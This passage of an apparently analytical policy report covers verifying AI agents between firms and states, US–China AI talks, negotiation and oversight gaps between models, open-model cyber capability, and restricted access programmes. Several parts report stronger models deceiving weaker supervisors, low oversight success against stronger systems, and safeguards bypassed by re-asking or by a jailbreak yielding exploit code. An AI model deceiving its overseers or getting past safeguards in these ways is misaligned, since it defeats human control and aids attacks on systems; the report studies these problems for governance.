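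None of these measures constrains an operator that runs a model on its own hardware and does not need anyone else's cooperation. An agent can break into a hospital's computers, for example, without presenting credentials for the hospital to accept. People who say that models with released weights cannot be held to the protocol are right about this kind of harm, and the hospital has to rely on its own security.

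### How openness helps with verification

Although public weights let an operator remove a safeguard, Bateman and colleagues point out that independent researchers can also find design flaws in an open model and help to fix them. A pharmacists' association, for example, could test a popular model on thousands of pairs of similar drug names and publish the results without asking its developer. The association would still have to rely mostly on such tests, because nobody can yet analyse a model's weights as fully as ordinary program code.

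Open weights also preserve evidence. The developer of a closed model can change or retire it, which may leave an investigator with nothing to test, as happened with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. An auditor with a copy of an open-weight model can test the same version years later, even if the developer has gone out of business.

An operator that uses an open model does not depend on one vendor's prices, rules or continued existence, and it has more control over its data. A hospital, for example, can run the model on its own computers and keep its patients' records there, but any duty imposed on cloud hosts would then not apply.

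Bateman and colleagues note that a closed model loses its safety advantage over open ones if its developer lets customers adapt it freely and does not monitor them or enforce its terms of use. In that case, a careful operator of an open model could be the safer counterparty.

### Willing and unwilling operators

People disagree partly because they have different operators in mind. A willing operator of an open-weight model can give an auditor the model's altered weights, so it may be easier to verify than the operator of a closed model, who needs the developer's help. An unwilling operator can refuse every request, and no existing provenance test can reliably expose it from the model's answers alone.

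Some operators would prefer not to cooperate but want customers. They would be affected most if counterparties refused to deal with them, and there may be many of them. To find out, researchers could run a trial in a marketplace where some buyers accept only agents with a registered hash and a responsible person. They would count how many operators supplied proof, how many left and how many cheated. They could also pay some operators to disguise their models, to test whether audits could catch the cheats.

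It would also help if incident records noted where a model ran and which services its operator relied on. Investigators rarely have a reason to record this, but it would show how much of the harm each measure could address. Duties on hosts and payment companies would be worth imposing if most harmful agents ran on rented machines or took card payments. If most ran on private hardware and caused harm without anyone else's cooperation, those duties would mainly burden honest operators.

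### The supplier's altered model

The supplier in the medicine order altered its model privately and runs it on its own server. It has never uploaded the altered copy to a repository, and it has no cloud host. A payment company could insist on knowing who the supplier is, but the distributor already knows that. The strongest pressure therefore comes from the distributor, which can refuse to place an order until the supplier registers the hash of its current weights and has an auditor test that copy on similar drug names.

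The distributor should not accept the original model's certificate for the supplier's model, even if comparing the weights confirms that the supplier's model descends from the original.

If the supplier refuses, the distributor can normally buy elsewhere. But during a shortage, the supplier may be the only company with hydralazine in stock, and the distributor may have to buy from it anyway. In that case, a pharmacist should check the supplier's boxes before they go to the clinics.

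## Whether governments would let their systems be checked

A distributor can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't register its model, but it has much less power over a government. The health ministry in the medicine order may be its largest customer, and the ministry's country sets the laws on what the distributor can ask to see. Two governments that want to check each other's agents have a harder problem, because neither has to obey the other's courts or needs the other's approval to operate.

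### What three kinds of system could disclose

A government's willingness to disclose anything depends largely on what the agent does.

| System | What the government could disclose | To whom | Main legal obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-service agents, such as one that orders medicines | The model, its test results and the records of a particular transaction | Counterparties, public auditors, courts and often the public | Privacy law and commercial confidentiality |
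| Agents used by regulators, such as one that reviews licence applications | The rules it applied, signed decisions and hashes of its working papers | The regulated company, courts and partner regulators | Protection of internal deliberations and of companies' trade secrets |
| Defence and intelligence agents | General policy, and perhaps yes-or-no answers about agreed limits | Cleared legislators and inspectors, close allies and, rarely, a rival state | Classification and official secrets laws |

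The health ministry could show the distributor nearly everything that matters to their dispute, including the officer's approval and the limits the ministry set for its agent. Many countries have freedom of information laws that presume disclosure unless an exemption applies. If the agent estimated demand from patients' records, privacy law would stop the ministry from handing over those records, but the ministry could still disclose the resulting order. How sensitive the information is depends on what the agent is used for as well as which department uses it. An army could reveal an order for office chairs with little risk, but an order for malaria tablets might show where it plans to send troops.

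Regulators have good reasons to keep some of an agent's work private. A company that could read the agent's notes might learn which safety claims the agent checks least carefully. US freedom of information law exempts internal deliberations and trade secrets, and federal officials can be prosecuted for disclosing a company's confidential information without authority. A shared docket that holds only signed disclosures, like the one Dave and colleagues designed for nuclear licensing, fits within these limits. Partner regulators could see more. US and EU medicines regulators already rely on each other's factory inspections, and they could extend this to audits of agents.

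Such cooperation is harder between countries with conflicting rules. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argue that the EU, the United States and China are developing incompatible frameworks for governing AI, including the credentials that agents use to act. For example, Chinese law requires official approval before anyone gives a foreign court or law enforcement agency data stored in China. An operator might therefore have to disobey either a foreign court's order to produce an agent's records or a domestic ban on sending them.

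Defence and intelligence systems are the hardest to check. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the US government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends the case. Secrecy can hide mistakes, but it also has a military purpose, because an enemy that knew which model identified targets could search for images that fool it. An inspector could also be a spy. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that state-backed hacking groups already exploit poorly managed machine credentials for espionage, and credentials for monitoring a rival's AI would be an obvious target. A government can let its own cleared inspectors examine these systems, but a rival has little reason to trust their conclusions.

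### State immunity, bonds and lawsuits

Suppose the ministry's own agent had written hydroxyzine in the order, and the ministry refused to pay for a medicine it couldn't use. The distributor could sue in the ministry's country, since governments commonly allow themselves to be sued at home over ordinary contracts. If it distrusted those courts and sued abroad, it would have to overcome state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally cannot judge another state.

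Many countries make an exception for commercial dealings. The United States and the United Kingdom adopted theirs in the 1970s, and China's took effect in January 2024. US courts look at the nature of the act, and buying medicine is commercial even when a government does it. Chinese courts must also consider the act's purpose, so the ministry could argue there that supplying public clinics is a government function.

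Even if the distributor won, it might not be able to collect. Courts usually protect embassy accounts, military property and central bank reserves from seizure. If the distributor expected to spend $10,000 on lawyers for a 30% chance of collecting $35,000, it would gain only $500 on average by suing (0.3 × 35,000 − 10,000). It would probably write off the loss and charge governments more in future.

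A bond avoids much of this problem if the ministry deposits the money before placing the order and an independent bank holds it. The contract should explicitly waive immunity for both the lawsuit and the seizure of assets, because a waiver of one does not necessarily cover the other. It should also set the bond close to the largest likely loss, since the distributor can't count on collecting more than the bond. Some public bodies would struggle to agree to more than a fixed deposit. US federal agencies, for example, generally cannot promise money Congress has not appropriated, which rules out most open-ended promises to cover losses.

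A bond would also deter a ministry less than it would a company, because the officials who set up the agent would not lose their own money. An audit that names the responsible office may do more to make them careful.

Immunity protects defence and intelligence systems most. In 2017, a US appeals court dismissed a claim by an American who said that Ethiopia's government had infected his computer in Maryland with spyware. The court held that the exception to immunity for wrongs committed in the United States did not apply, because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad. A company could meet the same obstacle if a foreign intelligence agency's AI agent entered its network. It would have to ask its own government to complain, and the outcome would depend on relations between the two states.

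### Why sceptics expect states to refuse

Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that cooperation on AI has become nearly impossible. In its view, China cannot accept verification that gives a third party access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to restrict them through an international agreement. Each country also hopes more capable AI will give it a strategic advantage that the other can't match.

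Weak institutions add to the difficulty. Chatham House notes that most international bodies lack the power to enforce limits, and that because the UN seeks consensus, its agreements can be limited to what the least willing member will accept. National regulators often rely on developers' own reports because they lack the staff and computers to test advanced models. The UK committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, but Chatham House says major laboratories spend more than that in a week. It thinks serious international governance may emerge only after a crisis.

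President Trump's public statements support this view. At the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI.)

The argument about China's weights is strongest for unreleased and military models, because several leading Chinese developers already publish the weights of their other models. The argument about US incentives leaves out what the United States might gain from checks on China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government with that worry has reason to want evidence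 about Chinese systems, though it may still refuse to provide any about its own.

### How a check could protect secrets

Verification need not give any foreign official access to the weights, which is the best reply to Chatham House. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar difficulty when they want to confirm that a container holds a warhead, because detailed radiation measurements could reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier solves this by sealing the detector in a box that displays only whether the measurement passed. Britain and Norway built and tested one together, using an ordinary radioactive source in place of a warhead.

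Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for AI, mostly to check large training runs. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could compare these snapshots with the developer's account of how it trained the model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also consider how states could check models in use. Their approach combines security features in chips with separate monitoring devices and evidence from people, including whistleblowers.

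Suppose two states promise that their large data centres will run only models that have passed an agreed test for dangerous hacking ability. A check could work as follows:

1. **Declaration.** Each state lists its large data centres and the number of AI chips in each. The other state compares the list with satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales.
2. **Commitment.** Before a model starts work, its operator registers a hash of the weights. Devices on the data centre's network cables record hashes of what goes in and out, while the data itself stays inside.
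3. **Sampled re-running.** The inspecting state chooses some moments at random. The operator takes the corresponding inputs, outputs and weights to a jointly trusted facility, a small set of computers with no outside connection that both states have examined. The computers compare the material with the registered hashes, repeat the work with an allowance for rounding, and give the model the hacking test. Only "pass" or "fail" leaves the room, and both states watch the operator destroy the storage.
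4. **Tamper-evident hardware.** Inspectors put seals on the network devices and chip cabinets. Each seal has a random physical pattern that is hard to copy, so they can tell whether someone has opened or replaced it.
5. **Inspection.** Inspectors visit the sites, count chips, examine seals and interview staff. They also look for equipment or cables that the state has not declared.

This procedure reveals very little information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 1,000 answers carry at most 125 bytes, whereas a large model's weights can fill a terabyte. But even one answer can be highly sensitive, such as whether a certain model helps to track submarines. The states would therefore have to agree on every question in advance. The number and timing of checks could also reveal how busy a site is.

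Both states would worry about the computers in the trusted facility. The host fears that they will leak its weights, and the inspector fears that they will pass everything. One solution is for the host to supply ten identical computers. The inspector picks one at random for the check and takes four of the others home to dismantle. If dismantling always exposes a rigged computer, the host does best by rigging two of them, and even then it has only about an 11% chance of getting a rigged one into use without discovery:

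(2/10) × (5/9) × (8/8) ≈ 0.11

Here, 2/10 is the chance that the inspector uses a rigged computer, and 5/9 is the chance that the other rigged one is not among the four taken home. The other eight are not rigged, so the last factor is 1. The host never has to hand over a computer that has held its weights. In practice, dismantling may miss a cleverly altered chip, which would improve the host's chances.

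Another proposal replaces the fixed test with a trusted AI intermediary. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system that could examine highly sensitive information and verify that the parties were keeping an agreement, without being able to disclose the information to either side. This could cover rules too complicated for a simple comparison. But both states would have to trust the intermediary's model, and the material it examined might contain hidden instructions meant to mislead it. Forethought ranks its six main proposals roughly by how achievable they are with current technology, and puts this one last.

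| Method | Closest working example | Status for AI agreements between states |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Declarations of nuclear sites | Feasible now, but the US–China arrangements announced so far do not include them |
| Sampled re-running | Karvonen and colleagues' tests on open-weight models | Tested by researchers, not by rival states |
| Jointly trusted facility | The British and Norwegian information barrier | A design on paper |
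| Tamper-evident hardware | Seals on nuclear material | Parts exist, but a state would attack them with far more resources than a thief |
| Inspection | Visits under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties | Familiar in other fields, not in use for AI data centres |
| Trusted AI intermediary | Ordinary language models that summarise documents | A sketch |

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they describe still need to be built or rigorously tested. Recent attacks on the attestation keys in commercial chips are worrying because the state under inspection would own the building where the chips are kept and could work on the hardware for months. That is a good reason to combine several methods that fail in different ways. For example, a state that forged its chips' reports would still have to fool the network devices and stop its engineers from revealing the forgery.

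### Counting equipment and judging conduct

Arms control has worked best where inspectors could count something. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Missiles, submarines and bombers are large, so each side could check the other's declarations against its own satellite images. A limit on AI chips in large data centres would similarly apply to objects that inspectors could count.

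Sampling works well for such limits because a violation has to be fairly large to be useful. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and somebody has tampered with 1,000 of them. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951). If only ten had been tampered with, inspectors would need to examine about 26,000 for the same chance. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but a finished agent may run on a single server. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a state had not trained a forbidden model at a declared site and still miss a permitted model that was doing something prohibited.

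A promise about conduct is harder to check, because permitted and forbidden activities can involve the same equipment. Work on a vaccine, for example, can look much like work on a weapon, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme.

A promise to keep people in charge of military decisions is also a promise about conduct. A satellite can't show whether an officer approved a strike, and one change to a configuration file could remove the approval step after the inspectors left. The promise is vague, too. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether it is enough for a commander to approve a whole operation or whether they must confirm every strike.

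States could make some conduct easier to check by requiring an officer to sign each strike order with a personal hardware key and immediately register a hash of the signed order. Months later, when the details were less sensitive, inspectors could compare the number of signatures with the number of strikes known from other sources. If one officer had signed 600 orders in an hour, or one every six seconds on average, inspectors would have good reason to doubt that anyone had considered them. But signing more slowly wouldn't prove that the officer had thought carefully, and a state could leave a secret system out of the scheme.

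The conduct of public-service agents is much easier to check, because the ministry and the distributor each hold part of the record and neither has to reveal a military capability.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have begun to exchange information about AI risks, although they haven't agreed to any of the checks described above. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carries the Chinese commerce ministry's account. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents.

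The two governments' written statements are similar, but they name the talks differently. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the US text uses "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "SI". The difference in names may be harmless, but neither text defines an incident, and the communication channel for AI incidents can't work well until the two governments agree on what should go through it.

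VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports specialists' views on what the channel would involve. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for alerting each other. They would also need technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

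Suppose an agent built on a US model disabled a Chinese hospital's computers. A prompt alert from the US government could help China repair them and make China less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But China would have only the US government's word that it was an accident. The alert would be more convincing if it came with records that the operator had already registered in an independent log. The channel also can't help until somebody discovers the incident, and in the Medicare portal case that took about two months.

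Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

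Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That would be broader than the commitment Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

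The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Both countries are using their trade negotiators to prepare for the talks, which could make the dialogue vulnerable to trade disputes. The US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China objected. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

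These events do not refute Chatham House's view. Talks are no longer at a standstill, but governments choose whether to send alerts about themselves, and neither side has accepted outside access to a model, data centre or military system. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

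### What would show that states accept checks

Another statement that people must control AI would be weak evidence, since a government gives up almost nothing by making one. A text that defined "major military operation" and the required human decision would be stronger evidence, because each side could then accuse the other of breaking it. The two governments could also publish a threshold for the incident channel, require their companies to report incidents that met it, and practise with a simulated case. An early alert about a real and embarrassing incident would be better evidence still, especially if the other country would not otherwise have found out.

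Public-service agents could provide evidence sooner. If a health ministry included a waiver of immunity and a funded bond in its medicine contracts, and let an outside auditor test its agent, it would show that a state can accept checks on ordinary business. This would be little evidence that the state would open its defence systems.

The two countries could also test the jointly trusted facility without putting secrets at risk. Each would bring the same published open-weight model and a set of made-up records, some showing violations of an agreed rule. Teams from both sides would try to sneak violations past the check and to extract information meant to stay inside. The trial would produce the first useful figures on how often such a facility misses a violation or leaks a secret. Since anyone can already download the model, neither government could cite protecting its weights as a reason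 to refuse.

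## Limits on capability and access

Two agents that deal with each other can pass every check on identity, records and models and still have a capability gap, which is a difference in ability between them. If the distributor's agent runs on a much stronger model than the ministry's, it may mislead the software that monitors it or talk the ministry into a worse price.

Capability spread is a separate problem, concerning how widely people hold a given ability and how fast others acquire it. A developer may offer its strongest model only to a few vetted companies, but if a free model can do the same things six months later, people who never agreed to any rules can do them too. Measures against one problem can worsen the other, because restricting the strongest models slows the spread of their capabilities but leaves everyone without access facing agents stronger than their own.

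### Negotiating with a stronger agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models negotiated the prices of consumer goods in a zero-sum game. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, those with more parameters got larger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1. The seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's, so a ministry that upgraded its purchasing agent might gain less than it hoped.

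*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is closer to the medicine order, because it studies supply-chain bargaining with private information. Pairing a flagship model with a weaker one from the same family did not significantly reduce the total gains from trade, but the stronger model captured more of them. As a seller, it did so by holding out for more rounds. The choice of model within a family shifted the division of the gains by about 17 percentage points, while differences in patience shifted it by about 40. When the models came from different providers, the more capable one did not always do better.

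Model size is also an unreliable guide to how well an agent negotiates. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) simulated house sales, including some in which one party had a stronger position. In one scenario, the buyer wanted to pay $225,000, could pay up to $235,000 and had no other house in view. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, frequently captured the whole surplus as a seller, meaning the gap between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. GPT-4o-mini did poorly even when it had the advantage.

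All of these are simulations, and the two from 2025 used models that are now well behind the best. But if patience matters more than the model, a ministry that is about to run out of hydralazine will bargain badly however good its agent is. It can protect itself by ordering early, asking several distributors for quotes and setting a maximum price. A cleverer agent cannot argue its way past the $40,000 limit in the ministry's delegation if ordinary software enforces that limit.

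### Monitoring a stronger agent

A weaker model may also have to judge whether a stronger one is behaving properly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats this as a contest and rates both sides with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. In the standard formula, a player rated D points below an opponent should win this share of games:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With a gap of 400 points, the share is 1/11, or about 9%. But a gap in general ability may matter more in some tasks than in others, so the researchers measured how general ability translated into performance in four games. They calculated that oversight of a system 400 points stronger in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% in finding a backdoor in computer code and 9.4% in a war game. These rates fell further against stronger systems.

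These figures are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Nesting narrows the capability gap at each step, but every step has to succeed. If a chain covers the 400 points in two steps of 200, the standard formula gives the overseer a 24% chance of success at each step and about 6% at both, which is worse than the 9% for a single step. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed about 58% of the time (0.76² ≈ 0.58). A chain of monitors therefore helps only with tasks that are easier to check than to cheat at.

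A stronger agent may also be more likely to deceive. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which examines negotiations between unequal models, cites research in which stronger models deceived weaker supervisors in several experimental settings, and did so more as the capability gap grew.

The protocol should therefore use checks that need no judgement wherever it can. A program that compares two product codes works equally well however capable the agent being checked is. Where judgement is needed, such as when deciding whether a substitute drug is acceptable, the debate result suggests having a second agent argue the opposite case. That agent would need a model of similar strength, which the ministry can obtain only if a developer grants access.

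### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged frontier closed models by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, about 148 to 159, is wider than the average eight-point gap between open and closed models, so comparing any one pair gives only a rough estimate of how far open models lag behind.

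The lag on some tasks also differs from the average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of interpreting photos of furniture assembly. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to the ECI, the lag would be nearly eight months. But testers often run open models through outside hosts, and according to the post, poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are.

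A short lag also doesn't mean open models are nearly as good as the best closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on a different index after 3.4 months. Both scored about 51, but Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

Hacking ability matters most for access rules, because an outsider could use it against agents and services that follow the protocol. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that two leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

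AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated network attacks. One attack required 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would fare against a well-protected hospital.

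Open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although repetition may not make up for a lack of skill. Safeguards did little to stop the testers, who got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

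AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought unusually large advances in April 2026. A later joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggests matching them may take longer. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading US models at exploiting 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

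### What this means for a rule that takes 18 months

Suppose countries start to negotiate a rule on the day a dangerous new model appears, and the rule takes effect 18 months later. If open models catch up after L months, people outside the agreement will have had the same ability for

18 − L months

before the rule begins. That is 14 months with a lag of four months, 11 with seven, and 10 with eight. A rule that only restricted access to that closed model would start too late unless the lag exceeded 18 months.

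Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, for example, in April 2026, so a rule that took 18 months from then would start in October 2027. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. If that forecast is right, those companies would have such models four to ten months before the rule started.

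The negotiators could avoid part of this problem by basing the rule on test results instead of named models, and by letting technical staff update the tests without a new treaty. They could also regulate what an agent is trying to do. For example, a DNA synthesis company can demand the same proof from a customer whether the customer's model is closed, open or unknown. In the meantime, developers can restrict their own models, which gives defenders at least a few months to prepare.

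### Restricting access to give defenders time

The main argument for restriction is that a developer that is too cautious can widen access later, but one that releases weights too early cannot recall them. Starting with a few trusted users also lets a developer discover problems while it can still cut off access.

Anthropic used this argument for Mythos Preview, which it decided not to release generally. *Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical.

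The number of flaws found strengthens the case for delaying wider access. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, so attackers who got the model at the same time as defenders could exploit many of them before anyone fixed them. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the arrangement in June, then replaced it in October with the three levels of access described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

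OpenAI started with broader access. In April, it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was extending its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants can confirm their identity with a photo of a government document, but Willison (2026) points out that the most permissive tools require a further application. In May, OpenAI set out three levels of access in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

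| Developer and level | Who can get it | Main proof | Examples of permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Any user | No special proof | General work |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Identity and a defensive purpose | Analysing malware, testing whether a fix works |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Stronger verification and a login that resists phishing | Authorised attacks on live systems |
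| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity document or business registration, and basic account security | Responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Evidence of past security work, background checks and controlled devices | Authorised attacks, developing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, with up to 25 users | A detailed review with the US government, and authority to test the systems | Authorised attacks on power grids and payment networks |

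A higher access level mainly gives a user more permission rather than a more capable model. In OpenAI's example, the default version of GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploits a published flaw. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the code for a practice program but would not use it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack on the live site and tested it on the practice program.

Both programmes also depend on the developer being able to see how people use the model. OpenAI may limit access for customers whose data it does not retain or who use the model through another company's platform. Anthropic generally requires data retention and can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees a violation of its policies.

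### Who loses when access is narrow

Attackers also choose targets outside vetted programmes, so everyone with a computer to protect has some claim to the best defensive tools. Anthropic accepts much of this argument and estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need advanced cyber capabilities. In June, about 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of that number, had access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

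Narrow access also affects competition. A security company with early access can find flaws that its rivals miss and win their customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Volunteers who maintain widely used programs probably can't afford to lobby as large companies can. Narrow access also benefits AI developers, because a company that builds its security around one developer's restricted model will find it hard to switch.

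Countries are in a similar position. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, although most supplied infrastructure to many other countries. A hospital in a country without a partner could therefore benefit when a partner fixed software the hospital used, but it could not use the model to examine its own network. Under the October rules, a foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access must pass a review in which the US government takes part. The company's own government might not want it to share details of its weaknesses.

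Restrictions can also limit monitoring. Anthropic's programme does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves, so a company could not use it to sell small hospitals a security agent that hospital staff direct. Some safety studies also need a model's weights, which none of these levels gives researchers.

Funding can ease some of these problems. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Individuals can also apply for Anthropic's lowest level of access, and the company aims to decide within two days.

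For a sudden advance like Mythos Preview, a short period of narrow access seems justified, because defenders have thousands of flaws to repair and early release is hard to undo. That justification weakens every month as other models catch up. Developers should publish their criteria for access, let rejected applicants appeal to someone else, and widen access on a schedule unless they find a specific reason to stop.

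### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, an order to restrict access by nationality ended up affecting everyone. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality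 in real time, so it disabled both models for all users.

The controls lasted 18 days. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model became available again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced a milder measure, a request to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners.

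The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company repeated the exercise with other models and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If this is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the suspension denied them. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, and it says that the directive did not explain the government's specific concern.

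Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CyberScoop concluded that defenders would probably find Fable 5 even harder to use.

The episode suggests that an access rule should depend only on facts a service can check, because a service that cannot tell who is covered may have to exclude everyone. It also suggests that the rule should compare a model with the alternatives. Anthropic has proposed such a comparison for jailbreaks (techniques that get around a model's safeguards). The proposal would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

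A sudden withdrawal can also disrupt agents that have done nothing wrong. If the distributor's agent had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped taking orders that Friday evening, while the supplier's open-weight agent kept running. The distributor could switch to another model, but its customers would have tested only the old one. A contract for essential medicines should therefore name a second model that the buyer has tested, and a person who can take orders if both models fail.

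### A tiered rule

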